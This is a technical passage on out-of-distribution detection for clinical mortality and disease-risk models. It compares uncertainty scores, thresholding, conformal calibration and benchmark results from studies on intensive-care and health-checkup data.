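Converting log-odds to probability compresses differences near 0% and 100%. Raising the log-odds by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points to a risk of 50%, but only about 0.1 points to a risk of 1%. Patient C's log-odds can therefore vary widely across the network's versions while the probabilities vary little.

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, derive an approximation that makes the relationship clear. Mutual information is roughly half the ratio of variance to average probability, summed over the possible outcomes. With two outcomes, death and survival, this gives

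I ≈ ½ · (v/m + v/(1 − m)) = v / (2m(1 − m))

When the spread is small, log-odds variance is similarly close to v / (m(1 − m))². Predictive variance does not correct for the compression, mutual information divides by m(1 − m) once, and log-odds variance divides by it twice. Compared with patient A, patient C has about a quarter of the predictive variance, eight times the mutual information and 370 times the log-odds variance.

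Dividing once does not remove the effect completely. Smith and Gal point out that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, because it equals predictive entropy minus an average entropy that cannot be negative. Patient C's mutual information could therefore be at most 0.045, however much the predictions varied around the patient's average risk. A hospital that set its threshold at 0.05 would never flag a patient with an average risk this low.

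Researchers disagree about whether a score should depend on the average risk. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) criticizes mutual information for changing when all the predictions move up or down by the same amount. If patient A's predictions were 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 7% instead, the variance would still be 0.0002, but the mutual information would be about five times higher. Toure and Stephens regard this sensitivity as an advantage because it stops the score from vanishing for rare outcomes. Their argument is persuasive for hospital deaths, because most patients have low risks and a two-point disagreement matters much more at a risk of 5% than at 50%.

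*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) also objects that mutual information measures conflict between predictions rather than ignorance, and this objection applies to variance too. Suppose the sampled predictions were spread evenly over every risk from 0% to 100%, which seems a fair picture of knowing nothing. The mutual information would be 0.193, less than patient B's. If half the predictions were 0% and half were 100%, it would be 0.693, the highest possible value. *An Isotropic Approach* prefers a split based on variance partly because of such problems, but variance ranks these two cases in the same order, at 0.083 and 0.25. A developer should therefore treat either score as a measure of disagreement and test separately whether disagreement indicates unfamiliarity.

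In one test on newborns, the choice of score made a modest difference. Toure and Stephens trained a BNN on 44 features from adult intensive-care records and drew 512 predictions per patient. From the same predictions, variance gave a detection AUROC of 0.778, mutual information gave 0.802, and their approximation to mutual information gave 0.815. Results varied too much between training runs to separate the last two values. The network predicted very low risks of death for newborns, so many of them resembled patient C. With an ensemble, the three scores gave almost equal AUROCs of 0.750, 0.752 and 0.753.

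The same test shows why a large average increase in uncertainty can mislead. Average variance was 1.71 times as high for newborns as for familiar patients, the largest ratio for any score, yet variance separated the groups less well than mutual information did. Most patients in both groups had variances near zero, but a few had very high ones that raised the averages. The 230% increase that Ruhe and colleagues reported for newborns also compares averages, so it may mislead for the same reason.

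A developer also can't choose one score and use it with every network. Toure and Stephens compared ways of deciding which retinal photographs to refer to a specialist. Of the serious cases each method left unreferred, they measured the share that the network wrongly classed as safe. With a BNN, the best score used only the serious grades of disease and divided their variance by their average probability. It gave a share of 0.285, compared with 0.436 for mutual information. With MC dropout, the same score barely improved on mutual information, at 0.419 against 0.425.

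In *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support*, Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2024) found that log-odds variance was highest for intensive-care patients with extreme predicted risks, while mutual information was highest for those with intermediate risks. A flag based on either score may therefore partly repeat information the doctor already has from the predicted risk.

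### What a high variance rules out

Ruhe and colleagues proved that a prediction with high variance cannot be confidently wrong. Every sampled prediction lies between 0 and 1, so its square is never larger than the prediction itself. The average of the squares is therefore at most m. Since variance equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average,

v ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m)

The two sides are equal only if every sampled prediction is exactly 0 or 1. Solving for m gives the range of average risks that a given variance allows:

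½ − ½√(1 − 4v) ≤ m ≤ ½ + ½√(1 − 4v)

If the variance is 0.09, the square root is √0.64 = 0.8, so the average risk must lie between 10% and 90%.

This limits the size of the error. The usual measure is the log loss, which is −ln m if the patient dies and −ln(1 − m) if the patient survives. With a variance of 0.09, the loss is at most −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, which occurs when the average risk is 10% for a patient who dies or 90% for one who survives. The loss is at least −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, so high variance also rules out a prediction that is both confident and correct.

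A low variance does not limit the error in this way. At zero variance, the average prediction can still be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the loss can be any size. Patient C has the lowest variance of the three, but if C dies, the loss is −ln 0.0076, or 4.9. Patient B's loss is only 0.69 whether B lives or dies. The most serious errors are confident ones, and a flag based on high variance misses them. Ruhe and colleagues acknowledge that wrong predictions can have low uncertainty if the trained distribution over weights approximates the true posterior poorly.

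The bound also holds for any set of numbers between 0 and 1, including random ones. It therefore cannot show that a network's variance will be high for an unfamiliar patient, which is the property a flag needs.

Ruhe and colleagues also tested whether variance was related to error on familiar patients. The fifth of patients with the highest variance contributed about 20 times as much loss as the fifth with the lowest. Within the lowest fifth, the AUROC for mortality was close to 1. The BNN's variance also identified patients for whom a separate model, built from decision trees, made larger errors. The researchers suggested that a hospital could use a BNN only for its uncertainty and take the prediction from a more accurate model.

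Part of this result probably follows from the predicted risks alone. Most patients survive intensive care, and when a patient's predicted risk is near zero, its variance must be near zero too. Patients with such low predicted risks mostly survive, so their loss is small. Patients with intermediate risks can have higher variance, and any model will make larger errors on them because their outcomes are hard to predict. That would explain why the BNN's variance worked for the tree model too. A fairer test would check whether, among patients with similar predicted risks, those with higher variance have larger errors.

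### Setting the threshold

A variance of 0.01 may be ordinary for one network and extreme for another, so a developer cannot copy a threshold from someone else's model. The usual solution is to take it from the network's own scores on familiar patients:

1. Set aside records of familiar patients that played no part in training or tuning the network.
2. Decide how many sampled predictions to draw per record, and score every record that way.
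3. Take a high percentile of the scores as the threshold. With 1,000 records and the 95th percentile, 50 records lie above it.
4. Score a fresh set of familiar records and check that the software flags about 5% of them.

The records must be held out because training makes the network's versions agree on the training patients. Those patients' uncertainty scores will tend to be too low, and a threshold based on them would flag more than 5% of new familiar patients. Published medical systems differ in whether they set the threshold on held-out records. *Deep Neural Networks for ECG-Based Pulse Detection during Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* describes a system that advises rescuers on whether a patient has a pulse, but withholds its advice if its predictions vary too much across 100 dropout passes. The researchers chose the threshold on the training data, so that rescuers would get advice in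 80% to 100% of cases. *Slideflow*, a software package for analysing microscope slides, sets its thresholds by nested cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on some patients and sets the threshold on others.

Some developers choose the threshold that best catches wrong predictions. *Automated HER2 Scoring with Uncertainty Quantification Using Lensfree Holography and Deep Learning* describes a system for grading breast tumours that uses 256 dropout passes and a separate threshold for each of four grades. The researchers set these thresholds on validation data to catch over 30% of the errors while keeping as many correct results as possible. This method suits a system meant to reject doubtful cases, but it works less well for finding unfamiliar patients, because the errors in validation data come from familiar ones. Developers can set a percentile threshold without errors or examples of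 unfamiliar patients, which helps when they can't predict what those patients will be like.

The choice of percentile is still a judgement, and it can change the conclusion. In *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*, Lu and Ishwaran (2026) studied patients with deeply invasive oesophageal cancer, using a score based on distance from similar training patients. Among those with cancer in three to six lymph nodes, a surgeon had to remove about 3 nodes before patients stopped looking unfamiliar with a threshold at the 95th percentile, and 10 with a threshold at the 90th.

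The number of sampled predictions has to stay the same after the developer sets the threshold. The formula above divides by T, which makes the variance too small on average by a factor of (T − 1)/T, or 0.8 for five predictions and 0.99 for 100. More importantly, the estimated variance is noisier with fewer predictions. If the predictions are roughly normally distributed, its relative error is about √(2/(T − 1)), which is 71% with five predictions, 32% with 20 and 14% with 100. A hospital that set its threshold with 100 predictions and then cut the number to five to save time would flag a different set of patients, partly at random.

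The number of predictions per record that is enough for accuracy may be too small for a flag. In *TrustNet*, a system for detecting strokes on brain scans, accuracy levelled off at about 10 dropout passes, and the researchers used 20. But accuracy depends mainly on the average prediction, which settles sooner than the spread. For a BNN, the developer can also draw the weight samples once and reuse them for every patient, so that the same record always gets the same score, as it already does with an ensemble.

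The final check on fresh records should accept a range of flag counts. If the developer sets the threshold on 1,000 records and tests it on another 1,000, the expected number of flags is 50, but chance differences in both sets could easily produce a count between about 30 and 70.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a more formal version of the percentile threshold. It converts a new record's score into a p-value by comparing it with the scores of n held-out familiar records, the calibration set:

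p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

Suppose there are 999 calibration records, and 29 of them score at least as high as a new patient. The p-value is 30/1,000, or 0.03. If the hospital flags every patient with a p-value of 0.05 or less, this patient gets a flag.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 999 calibration patients, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top 50. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) stress in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that this holds for any score, whatever model produced it. The scores don't have to follow a normal distribution, and the network doesn't have to predict well.

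The guarantee holds for any score, so it does not ensure that the score can detect unfamiliar patients. If the software scored every patient at random, conformal calibration would still limit false alarms to 5%, but the software would catch only 5% of unfamiliar patients. Calibration keeps the order of the scores, so it cannot make them better at separating unfamiliar patients from familiar ones. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) also distinguishes the false-alarm guarantee from detection. In its simulations, targets of 1%, 5% and 10% gave actual false-alarm rates of 0.6–1.1%, 4.9–5.2% and 9.9–10.4%. The system also excluded at least 93.6% of the points from outside the permitted region, but that result depended on the score and was not guaranteed.

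The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration records and a new familiar record could swap places without changing the probabilities. The guarantee fails if the network has already learned from some of the calibration patients. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026), a study of computer-generated chest X-rays, the researchers audited 3,000 calibration images and found that they had already used images from 58 of the patients to fit an early version of the detector and from 28 others to tune it. They removed all 86, leaving 2,914. Intensive-care data carry a similar risk because many patients have several stays, so developers should put all of a patient's stays in either the training set or the calibration set.

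Exchangeability also fails when the population changes. If a hospital calibrates its flag one year and its patients are older and sicker the next, the guarantee no longer applies, and the share of flagged patients may move well away from 5%. A rise in the alarm rate might reveal the change, which is the idea behind alarms for whole batches of records. But a doctor cannot tell from one flag whether the patient is unusual or the calibration is out of date.

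Even without any change, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all familiar patients. The rate could be 2% for the 70% of patients who are younger and 12% for the 30% who are older, since 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 12% = 5%. Such a gap is plausible because Dusenberry and colleagues found that uncertainty rose with age. Doctors on a geriatric ward might then see far more false alarms than the hospital planned for. Setting a separate threshold for each age group would fix this but leave fewer records for calibrating each one.

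The number of calibration records matters because the 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn, and the hospital has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) show in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that, for a target α and n calibration records, the actual false-alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 999 records and a 5% target, the actual rate will usually be between about 4% and 6%. With 100 records, it could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. Very low targets need many more records. Bates and colleagues point out that with a 1% target, even 1,600 records leave a real possibility of a rate above 1.5%.

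Hospitals that want more certainty about their own calibration set can also apply a correction. It raises the p-values so that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, the false-alarm rate stays within its target at every threshold. With 1,000 calibration records, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. As a result, the software flags fewer unfamiliar patients.

Unfamiliar records hidden in the calibration set cause a similar problem. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that they make the p-values too conservative. Suppose 20 of 1,000 calibration records are really unfamiliar and have the highest scores. Only 30 of the top 50 records are then familiar, so the threshold flags about 3% of familiar patients instead of 5%, and it misses some unfamiliar patients that a clean set would catch. Hospital databases are likely to contain such records because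 nobody checks every chart for rare conditions and data errors.

### How many flags are right

Even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, most flags can be wrong if few records are out of distribution (OOD). Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 records, of which 100 are OOD. The software flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar records, which is 495, and half of the OOD records, which is 50. Only 50 of the 545 flags, or about 9%, are right.

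Even if the software caught all 100 OOD records at the same threshold, only 100 of 595 flags, or 17%, would be correct, because familiar patients outnumber unfamiliar ones by 99 to 1. If OOD records made up 10% of the total, as they might soon after a hospital opened a new type of ward, catching half of them would make 500 of 950 flags correct, or 53%. The share of correct flags therefore depends as much on the mix of patients as on the software.

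The absence of a flag is only mildly reassuring. Among the 9,455 unflagged records, 50 are OOD, so knowing that a record was not flagged lowers the chance that it is OOD from 1% to about 0.5%.

Hennhöfer and colleagues recommend that developers in this situation control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of all m records from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kα/m, where α is now the acceptable share of wrong flags. It then flags the k records with the smallest p-values. Conformal p-values are not independent, because they all depend on the same calibration set, but Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average over possible calibration sets.

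The requirement is hard to meet when unfamiliar patients are rare. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 10,000 patients are unfamiliar, and the hospital accepts that 20% of its flags will be wrong. Flagging 50 records then requires p-values of at most 50 × 0.2/10,000, or 0.001. With 999 calibration records, only a patient who scores higher than all of them gets a p-value that small. About 10 of the 9,900 familiar patients will score that high by chance, so roughly 40 of the unfamiliar patients must too. A score that catches only half of the unfamiliar patients at the 95th percentile is unlikely to place 40 of them above every calibration record, and the procedure might then flag nobody.

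A small calibration set makes this worse. With 99 calibration records, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, and the procedure cannot flag anyone unless at least 500 patients reach that value. Hennhöfer and colleagues did not have this problem when they tested their software on the Shuttle dataset, a standard test for anomaly detectors. With 1,000 calibration records and a 20% target, 18% of the flags were wrong and the software detected 99% of the anomalies. They were evidently much easier to find than unfamiliar patients usually are.

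The procedure also needs all the p-values at once. A hospital could run it overnight on the day's admissions, but a doctor who needs a warning at the bedside can't wait for the rest of the batch. Other versions decide on each record as it arrives, but Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that these are more conservative, so they will miss more of the unfamiliar patients.

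## Testing whether the flag finds unfamiliar patients

A threshold based on familiar patients controls false alarms but does not show how many unfamiliar patients the flag will catch. To measure that, researchers need records they know are unfamiliar. They usually have to create these records, and the results depend heavily on how they create them. In 2019 and 2020, three studies that shared authors tested uncertainty scores on MIMIC-III and reached very different conclusions.

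### How to build a test

A typical test has four steps:

1. Choose the records that will count as out-of-distribution (OOD) and keep them out of training.
2. Train the network on the other patients, holding some back as familiar test patients.
3. Compute an uncertainty score for the OOD records and for the familiar test records.
4. Calculate the detection AUROC from the two sets of scores.

For the OOD records, researchers can withhold a patient group, corrupt the values in ordinary records or bring in records from another hospital.

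Withholding a group of patients from training imitates what happens when a hospital begins to treat a kind of patient missing from the training data. The withheld records are real, so their values fit together as they do in an actual patient. But the group may be so similar to everyone else that no detector could find it. Withholding a large group also leaves less data for training. Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data*, selected 21,139 MIMIC-III stays, of which 18,299 were emergency or urgent admissions. Withholding those would leave at most 2,840 elective stays for training.

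Corrupting a value, for example by multiplying it by 1,000, imitates a faulty sensor, a software bug or a typing error. Researchers control the size of the error, so they can check whether uncertainty rises with it. But a real illness changes many features together, so success on corrupted values is weak evidence that the flag will find unusual patients. Multiplying also has no effect on a value of zero. If this leaves a fifth of the "corrupted" records unchanged, even a perfect detector can reach an AUROC of only 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

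Testing on records from another hospital most closely matches what happens when a hospital buys a model built elsewhere. Patients, equipment and recording habits all change at once, so a high detection AUROC does not show which difference affects the score. A score that responds only to a different way of recording blood pressure would do well on this test but would not detect an unusual patient in the original hospital.

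In *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, Azizmalayeri (2026) writes that clinical models perform worse in new settings because patients, institutional practices and data collection differ, and because care changes over time. Withholding a group of patients from training tests only a change in patients, so a thorough evaluation needs several test designs.

### Guidelines for choosing the groups

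Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, give practical advice on this. They recommend concentrating on groups close to the training population, which are harder to detect and more relevant to a hospital than wildly different data. They suggest testing:

- patients outside fixed criteria, such as an age or ethnic group
- patients outside criteria that can change during a stay, such as those on a ventilator or still far from discharge
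- patients with a new or rare disease.

Developers often already have records of unfamiliar patients, because they excluded some patients when they assembled the training data. They can use a single trained detector to score every excluded group. If too few patients were excluded, developers have to withhold groups from the training data and train a new detector for each withheld group.

The guidelines also warn that a detector may flag patients with rare outcomes as unfamiliar. If few patients in the training data died, for example, it may flag dying patients, whom a mortality model is meant to find. Developers should therefore check the scores separately for each outcome. They should also check which features produce a high score, using a method such as SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs. Clinicians can then judge whether the patients with the highest scores are unusual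 for medical reasons.

Zadorozhny and colleagues tried this on intensive-care data from Amsterdam, but they did not test BNNs, dropout or ordinary ensembles. Influenced by the poor results of 2020, they advised using density estimators instead. These models learn which records are common, without predicting an outcome. An autoencoder, for example, compresses a record into a few numbers and rebuilds the record from them, and a large error suggests that the record is unfamiliar. A normalizing flow calculates how probable a record is by transforming the data into a simple distribution.

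In one test, the familiar records came from patients' last day in intensive care and the OOD records from earlier days. Patients further from discharge are sicker, so their records should be easier to detect, and they were for every detector except DUE, a relative of SNGP. The flow detected records from four to five days before discharge almost perfectly. It also separated patients on a ventilator better than the other detectors, even though no feature directly recorded ventilation.

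To represent a new disease, the researchers used 130 patients with COVID-19 and 140 with suspected COVID-19. The flow's detection AUROC was above 0.90 for both groups. The high AUROC for suspected cases is slightly worrying, because some of those patients presumably did not have the disease. Both sets of records came from a separate collection made during the pandemic, so the flow may have partly detected a change in how the data were collected.

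### A higher average does not separate individuals

Ruhe and colleagues trained their BNN on 36,944 stays with 25 features each. Besides the newborns, they withheld patients from an ethnic minority, and the network's uncertainty was on average 130% higher for these patients than for familiar ones (p < 0.0001). As with the 230% average increase for newborns, the uncertainties of individual familiar and withheld patients may still overlap a great deal.

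Suppose 100 familiar patients all have a variance of about 0.01, as do 90 of 100 newborns, while the other ten newborns have a variance of 0.24. The newborns' average is 0.033, 230% higher than the familiar patients', but the detection AUROC is only 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, because the score ranks ten newborns above the familiar patients and orders everyone else more or less at random. A tiny p-value would show only that chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the averages, not that the score separates the two groups well. With thousands of patients, even a slight difference can have a tiny p-value.

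The newborn result holds up when measured properly. Ruhe and colleagues reported a detection AUROC of 0.759 for their BNN, against 0.498 for an ordinary network. For the ethnic minority, they gave only the average, so their paper doesn't show whether a flag would have worked.

### Ranking likely errors is a different job

An uncertainty score can also help find predictions that are likely to be wrong. Ruhe and colleagues found that loss rose with variance, and they also measured how well the score separated wrong predictions from correct ones. The AUROC was 0.837 for the BNN and 0.797 for an ordinary network's predicted probability. However, the ordinary network had a larger area under the precision–recall curve (0.377 against 0.326), which depends more on whether the highest-ranked cases are really errors. The comparison is rough because the two networks made different errors.

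Meijerink and colleagues examined both jobs in one study. They trained an ensemble of five networks, an MC dropout network and a bootstrapped ensemble of five logistic regressions, simple models that compute the log-odds as a weighted sum of the features. Their uncertainty score was the entropy of the average prediction, which doesn't directly measure how much the individual predictions differ. For comparison, they trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), a probabilistic autoencoder, and used its error in reconstructing each record.

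To test how well each score ranked errors, the researchers removed the most uncertain patients step by step and recalculated the mortality AUROC for the rest. The AUROC initially fell. Only 13% of the patients had died, and the networks had learned to be confident mainly about survivors, so removing uncertain patients removed most of the deaths, including those that the networks had ranked well.

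The researchers then gave deaths more weight in training, in proportion to their rarity. With 13.2% mortality, each death counted about 6.6 times as much as a survival. A patient whose true risk is 13% then gets a prediction near 50%, so predictions are most uncertain for patients of average risk, and the network can make confident predictions for obvious deaths as well as obvious survivals. With this weighting, the AUROC improved as the researchers removed patients with uncertain predictions, most of all for the ensembles. The weighting distorts the predicted risks, but a correction fitted on separate patients reduced the average gap between predicted and observed risk to about two percentage points.

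The ensembles had only a small advantage in practice. Meijerink and colleagues thought a hospital was unlikely to discard more than 20% of predictions, and at that level a single network did nearly as well as an ensemble.

The ensembles were poor at detecting withheld patients. For most of the 13 groups, which included ethnic groups and patients with particular diseases, the detection AUROC was close to 0.5. The VAE scored above 0.5 on every group, but it was no better than the other methods at detecting new diseases. It was also worse at ranking errors, and removing the patients it scored as most unusual slightly lowered the mortality AUROC. Some of those patients were probably extremely ill, which made them rare but their outcomes easy to predict.

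Flagging unfamiliar patients differs from ranking likely errors because an unfamiliar patient may be easy to predict and a familiar patient may be hard. When Ulmer and colleagues withheld elective admissions from MIMIC-III, most of their models still predicted deaths in that group with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, slightly better than for familiar patients. Conversely, a patient from a large, well-studied group with a true risk of 50% will often have an outcome that the model did not expect. That patient should get a high score from a method that ranks errors but should not trigger an out-of-distribution flag.

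Entropy makes the two even harder to separate because it depends on the average risk. Only 3.4% of the elective patients died, compared with 14.8% of the emergency patients. A network that has never trained on elective patients may therefore still give them low risks and low entropy, as happened in this study. The ensembles detected emergency patients best, possibly because of their higher risk.

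More encouragingly, Meijerink and colleagues saw in these results that the ensembles tended to be more uncertain about groups for which their predictions were poor, and they considered this probably the most important property. If this pattern were reliable, failing to detect an unfamiliar group would often be harmless, but the next study found a clear exception.

### Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà's tests

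Ulmer and colleagues made the broadest early comparison. They used the same 21,139 MIMIC-III stays, added 38,072 from eICU, and tested all three kinds of OOD record.

The researchers' models included an ordinary network, a version with recalibrated probabilities, and logistic regression. The stochastic networks were MC dropout, a BNN trained with Bayes by Backprop, and ordinary, bootstrapped and anchored ensembles. For each stochastic network, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the predictions, the predictive entropy and the mutual information. They also tested an autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA), a simpler density estimator.

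Most models predicted mortality about equally well, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85. The BNN was much worse, at 0.63 on MIMIC-III and 0.61 on eICU, even after the researchers tried 60 configurations on each database. They suspected that its prior was too simple for 588 features.

The withheld groups were men, women, Black patients, white patients, elective admissions, emergency admissions, patients with one of four diagnoses (acute kidney failure, epilepsy, complicated hypertension or thyroid disorders) and, in MIMIC-III, newborns. The models detected the newborns but failed on the other groups, and the two density estimators also did poorly on those groups. For elective admissions, the networks did much worse than the density estimators.

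The researchers had checked that the groups differed from the remaining training patients. In MIMIC-III, 70% of features had significantly different averages for newborns, 64% for elective admissions and 31% for women. But in a dataset this large, even very small differences can be significant. With 9,510 women and 11,629 men, a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations gives a p-value below 0.01, but a single feature with that difference would separate women from men with an AUROC of only about 0.51. In eICU, 81% of features differed for elective admissions, and the models still failed to detect them. The elective patients were scattered among the others in the researchers' plot, which suggests why.

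The emergency admissions are the most worrying case. When Ulmer and colleagues withheld them from MIMIC-III, most models predicted mortality for this group with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.74, against about 0.85 for familiar patients. Detection of these patients as unfamiliar was barely better than guessing. A hospital using such a model would have received worse predictions without reliable warning, and might have noticed only after treating many patients.

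Part of that fall probably came from the lack of training data, since emergency patients made up 87% of the stays. In eICU they made up under 3%, and the recalibrated network still achieved a mortality AUROC of 0.82 after training without them. The result therefore doesn't show how much emergency patients themselves differ from elective ones. The uncertainty scores still failed, though, because epistemic uncertainty should reveal a lack of data.

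For newborns, the mortality AUROC was even lower, between 0.34 and 0.38 for most models. That is worse than guessing, so newborns who died tended to receive lower predicted risks than those who survived. The uncertainty scores did flag these newborns, whose predictions were too unreliable to use without a warning.

To simulate corrupted values, the researchers multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 throughout the test set, and repeated this with 100 different features. For most models, uncertainty fell as the factor increased, when it should have risen, and the detection AUROC dropped far below 0.5. This happened because of how the networks extrapolate beyond their training data. Meijerink and colleagues had found the same effect with their ensembles.

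Only the autoencoder, PPCA, the anchored ensemble and the BNN avoided this. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that the anchors kept the ensemble's members different from one another. They attribute the BNN's success to underfitting, which is a poor reason to use it, since the sampled predictions of a network that has learned little may vary for every patient, familiar or not.

**Swapped databases.** Finally, the researchers trained models on either MIMIC-III or eICU and treated the other database as OOD. The autoencoder and PPCA did best in both directions. The BNN and the anchored ensemble did fairly well when trained on MIMIC-III and tested on eICU, but not in the reverse direction, so the researchers did not consider the result reliable.

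Failing to detect the change of database would have done little harm here, because most models had a mortality AUROC of 0.87 on the other database, no worse than on their own database. A perfect OOD detector would have flagged nearly every patient even though the predictions were good. Lu and Ishwaran argue more generally that a record can be unusual in features that do not affect the prediction, so a detector should concentrate on those that do.

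### Why the early studies disagree

| | Inputs | Source of uncertainty score | OOD records | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhe and colleagues | 25 features, with extreme values removed | BNN | Newborns and an ethnic minority | 0.759; no separate figure for the minority |
| Meijerink and colleagues | 714 features | Ensembles and MC dropout | 13 groups, without newborns; scaled features | Near 0.5 for most groups; below 0.5 for scaled features |
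| Ulmer and colleagues | 588 features | BNN, MC dropout, three kinds of ensemble and single models | 11 groups in MIMIC-III and 10 in eICU; scaled features; the other database | Good only for newborns among the groups; below 0.5 for most models on scaled features |

The studies' results on newborns are consistent, but their conclusions differ on whether those results extend to other patients. Newborns are an unusually easy test because their normal heart rate, blood pressure and blood chemistry differ from an adult's, while the records of women or thyroid patients often look like anyone else's.

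The results for ethnic minorities are also compatible. Ruhe and colleagues found that average uncertainty rose by 130%, while Ulmer and colleagues found that individual patients were almost impossible to separate.

Data cleaning probably mattered as well. Ruhe and colleagues removed values more than eight interquartile ranges out (the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the values). Extreme values of this kind made networks more confident in the later tests. A hospital could expect similar results only if it cleaned incoming records the same way.

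The largest gap in the evidence concerns BNNs. Ulmer and colleagues trained their BNN with the same method as Ruhe and colleagues, but it barely learned the task. The Ulmer study therefore gives good reason to doubt ensembles and MC dropout on subtly different patient groups, but provides much less evidence about a BNN that has trained successfully.

### The Chameleons benchmark

*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) tested 24 detectors on 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV. Seven detectors were density estimators, and the other 17 calculated a score from a trained mortality network's output or internal values. The researchers repeated the tests with three network designs: a simple network, a ResNet (which adds shortcuts between layers) and a transformer (which can relate each feature to the others). They repeated each experiment five times.

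The benchmark shows how well alternatives to MC dropout, BNNs and ensembles work and which tests are hard. It can't settle the argument about those three methods because it did not include them. The table gives the detection AUROC for a few methods. The familiar patients were white in the ethnicity test and over 70 in the age test. In the care-unit test, they had first gone to a unit for heart and blood-vessel patients.

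| Detector | Trained on eICU, tested on MIMIC-IV | Trained on MIMIC-IV, tested on eICU | Ethnicity (eICU) | Age (MIMIC-IV) | First care unit (MIMIC-IV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.551 | 0.568 | 0.794 |
| Normalizing flow | 1.000 | 0.874 | 0.611 | 0.516 | 0.318 |
| Distance inside the ResNet | 0.969 | 0.997 | 0.584 | 0.554 | 0.740 |
| Confidence of the simple network | 0.512 | 0.134 | 0.471 | 0.524 | 0.660 |
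| Confidence of the transformer | 0.743 | 0.661 | 0.484 | 0.534 | 0.776 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues concluded that detecting patients from another database was almost a solved problem, while detecting a similar group within the same database was still open. When the groups differed by age, no method did much better than guessing. The choice of groups may partly explain this, because even the best possible detector will score near 0.5 if the groups overlap almost completely. Training a classifier on labelled examples of both groups could help find that limit. If the classifier could not tell them apart, we could not expect an uncertainty score to do so.

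The results also show that choosing a detector from one study is risky. The normalizing flow had been among the best detectors in Amsterdam and scored perfectly in one direction between databases. On the care-unit test it scored 0.318, meaning it usually rated patients from unfamiliar units as more normal than familiar patients.

Distance worked much better than confidence with the simple network and the ResNet. The distance score in the table is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's internal values for a record lie from the average for training patients with the same outcome, allowing for how those values vary together. When the simple network was trained on MIMIC-IV and tested on eICU, its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.134, because confidence was usually higher for eICU patients than for MIMIC-IV patients.

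The same contrast appeared with corrupted values. When the researchers multiplied a feature in eICU by 10, 100 and 1,000, the AUROC for the simple network's confidence fell from 0.405 to 0.271 and then 0.142, while the AUROC for distance inside the ResNet rose from 0.744 to 0.889 and then 0.913. The AUROC for the transformer's confidence also rose, reaching 0.713, but a test on artificial data showed that the transformer could still be overconfident in some directions.

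Azizmalayeri and colleagues removed patients with missing values in the selected features, so their detectors did not have to handle the many gaps found in most hospital records. This may have made the tests easier than real hospital use.

In *Evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods in multi-label classification*, Barandas, Famiglini and colleagues (2024) compared five uncertainty methods on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Ensembles gave more robust uncertainty than single networks or stochastic methods such as MC dropout, but all had limitations when the data came from a different source. An electrocardiogram is a continuous signal, so the ranking may not hold for a table of laboratory values.

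### Does rejecting unfamiliar people improve predictions?

Detection AUROC gives every OOD record equal weight. Tosaki, Uchino and colleagues (2024) used a more practical measure in *Out-of-distribution Reject Option Method for Dataset Shift Problem in Early Disease Onset*. Their method, ODROP, withholds predictions for the people with the highest OOD scores, and they measured whether predictions for everyone else improved.

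Researchers trained models on health checkups in the Japanese city of Hirosaki to predict who would develop diabetes, high blood pressure or dyslipidemia (abnormal blood fats) within a year. They then tested the models on checkups from Wakayama, another part of Japan. The AUROC there was 0.11 lower for diabetes, 0.09 lower for dyslipidemia and 0.02 lower for high blood pressure.

The researchers compared five OOD scores, including the standard deviation of an ensemble's predictions and an estimate of its epistemic uncertainty. For diabetes, only the VAE helped. Rejecting the 31.1% of people with the largest reconstruction errors raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90, about the level in Hirosaki. For dyslipidemia, rejecting 34% with the VAE raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.76. For high blood pressure, the VAE made little difference and the ensemble scores worked better. Rejecting people by the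 epistemic score brought the AUROC to 0.875.

This result favors ensembles more than the earlier hospital tests did, but for only one of three diseases. The best score can depend on the outcome, even when the people and the change of location are the same.

Tosaki and colleagues measured the improvement at the highest point on each curve, which they chose after seeing the outcomes in Wakayama. A clinic would have to choose its rejection rate beforehand and would probably see a smaller improvement. Rejection also improved the AUROC by 0.015 to 0.021 within Hirosaki, where the location did not change. Some of the gain in Wakayama may therefore have come from removing people who are hard to predict anywhere.

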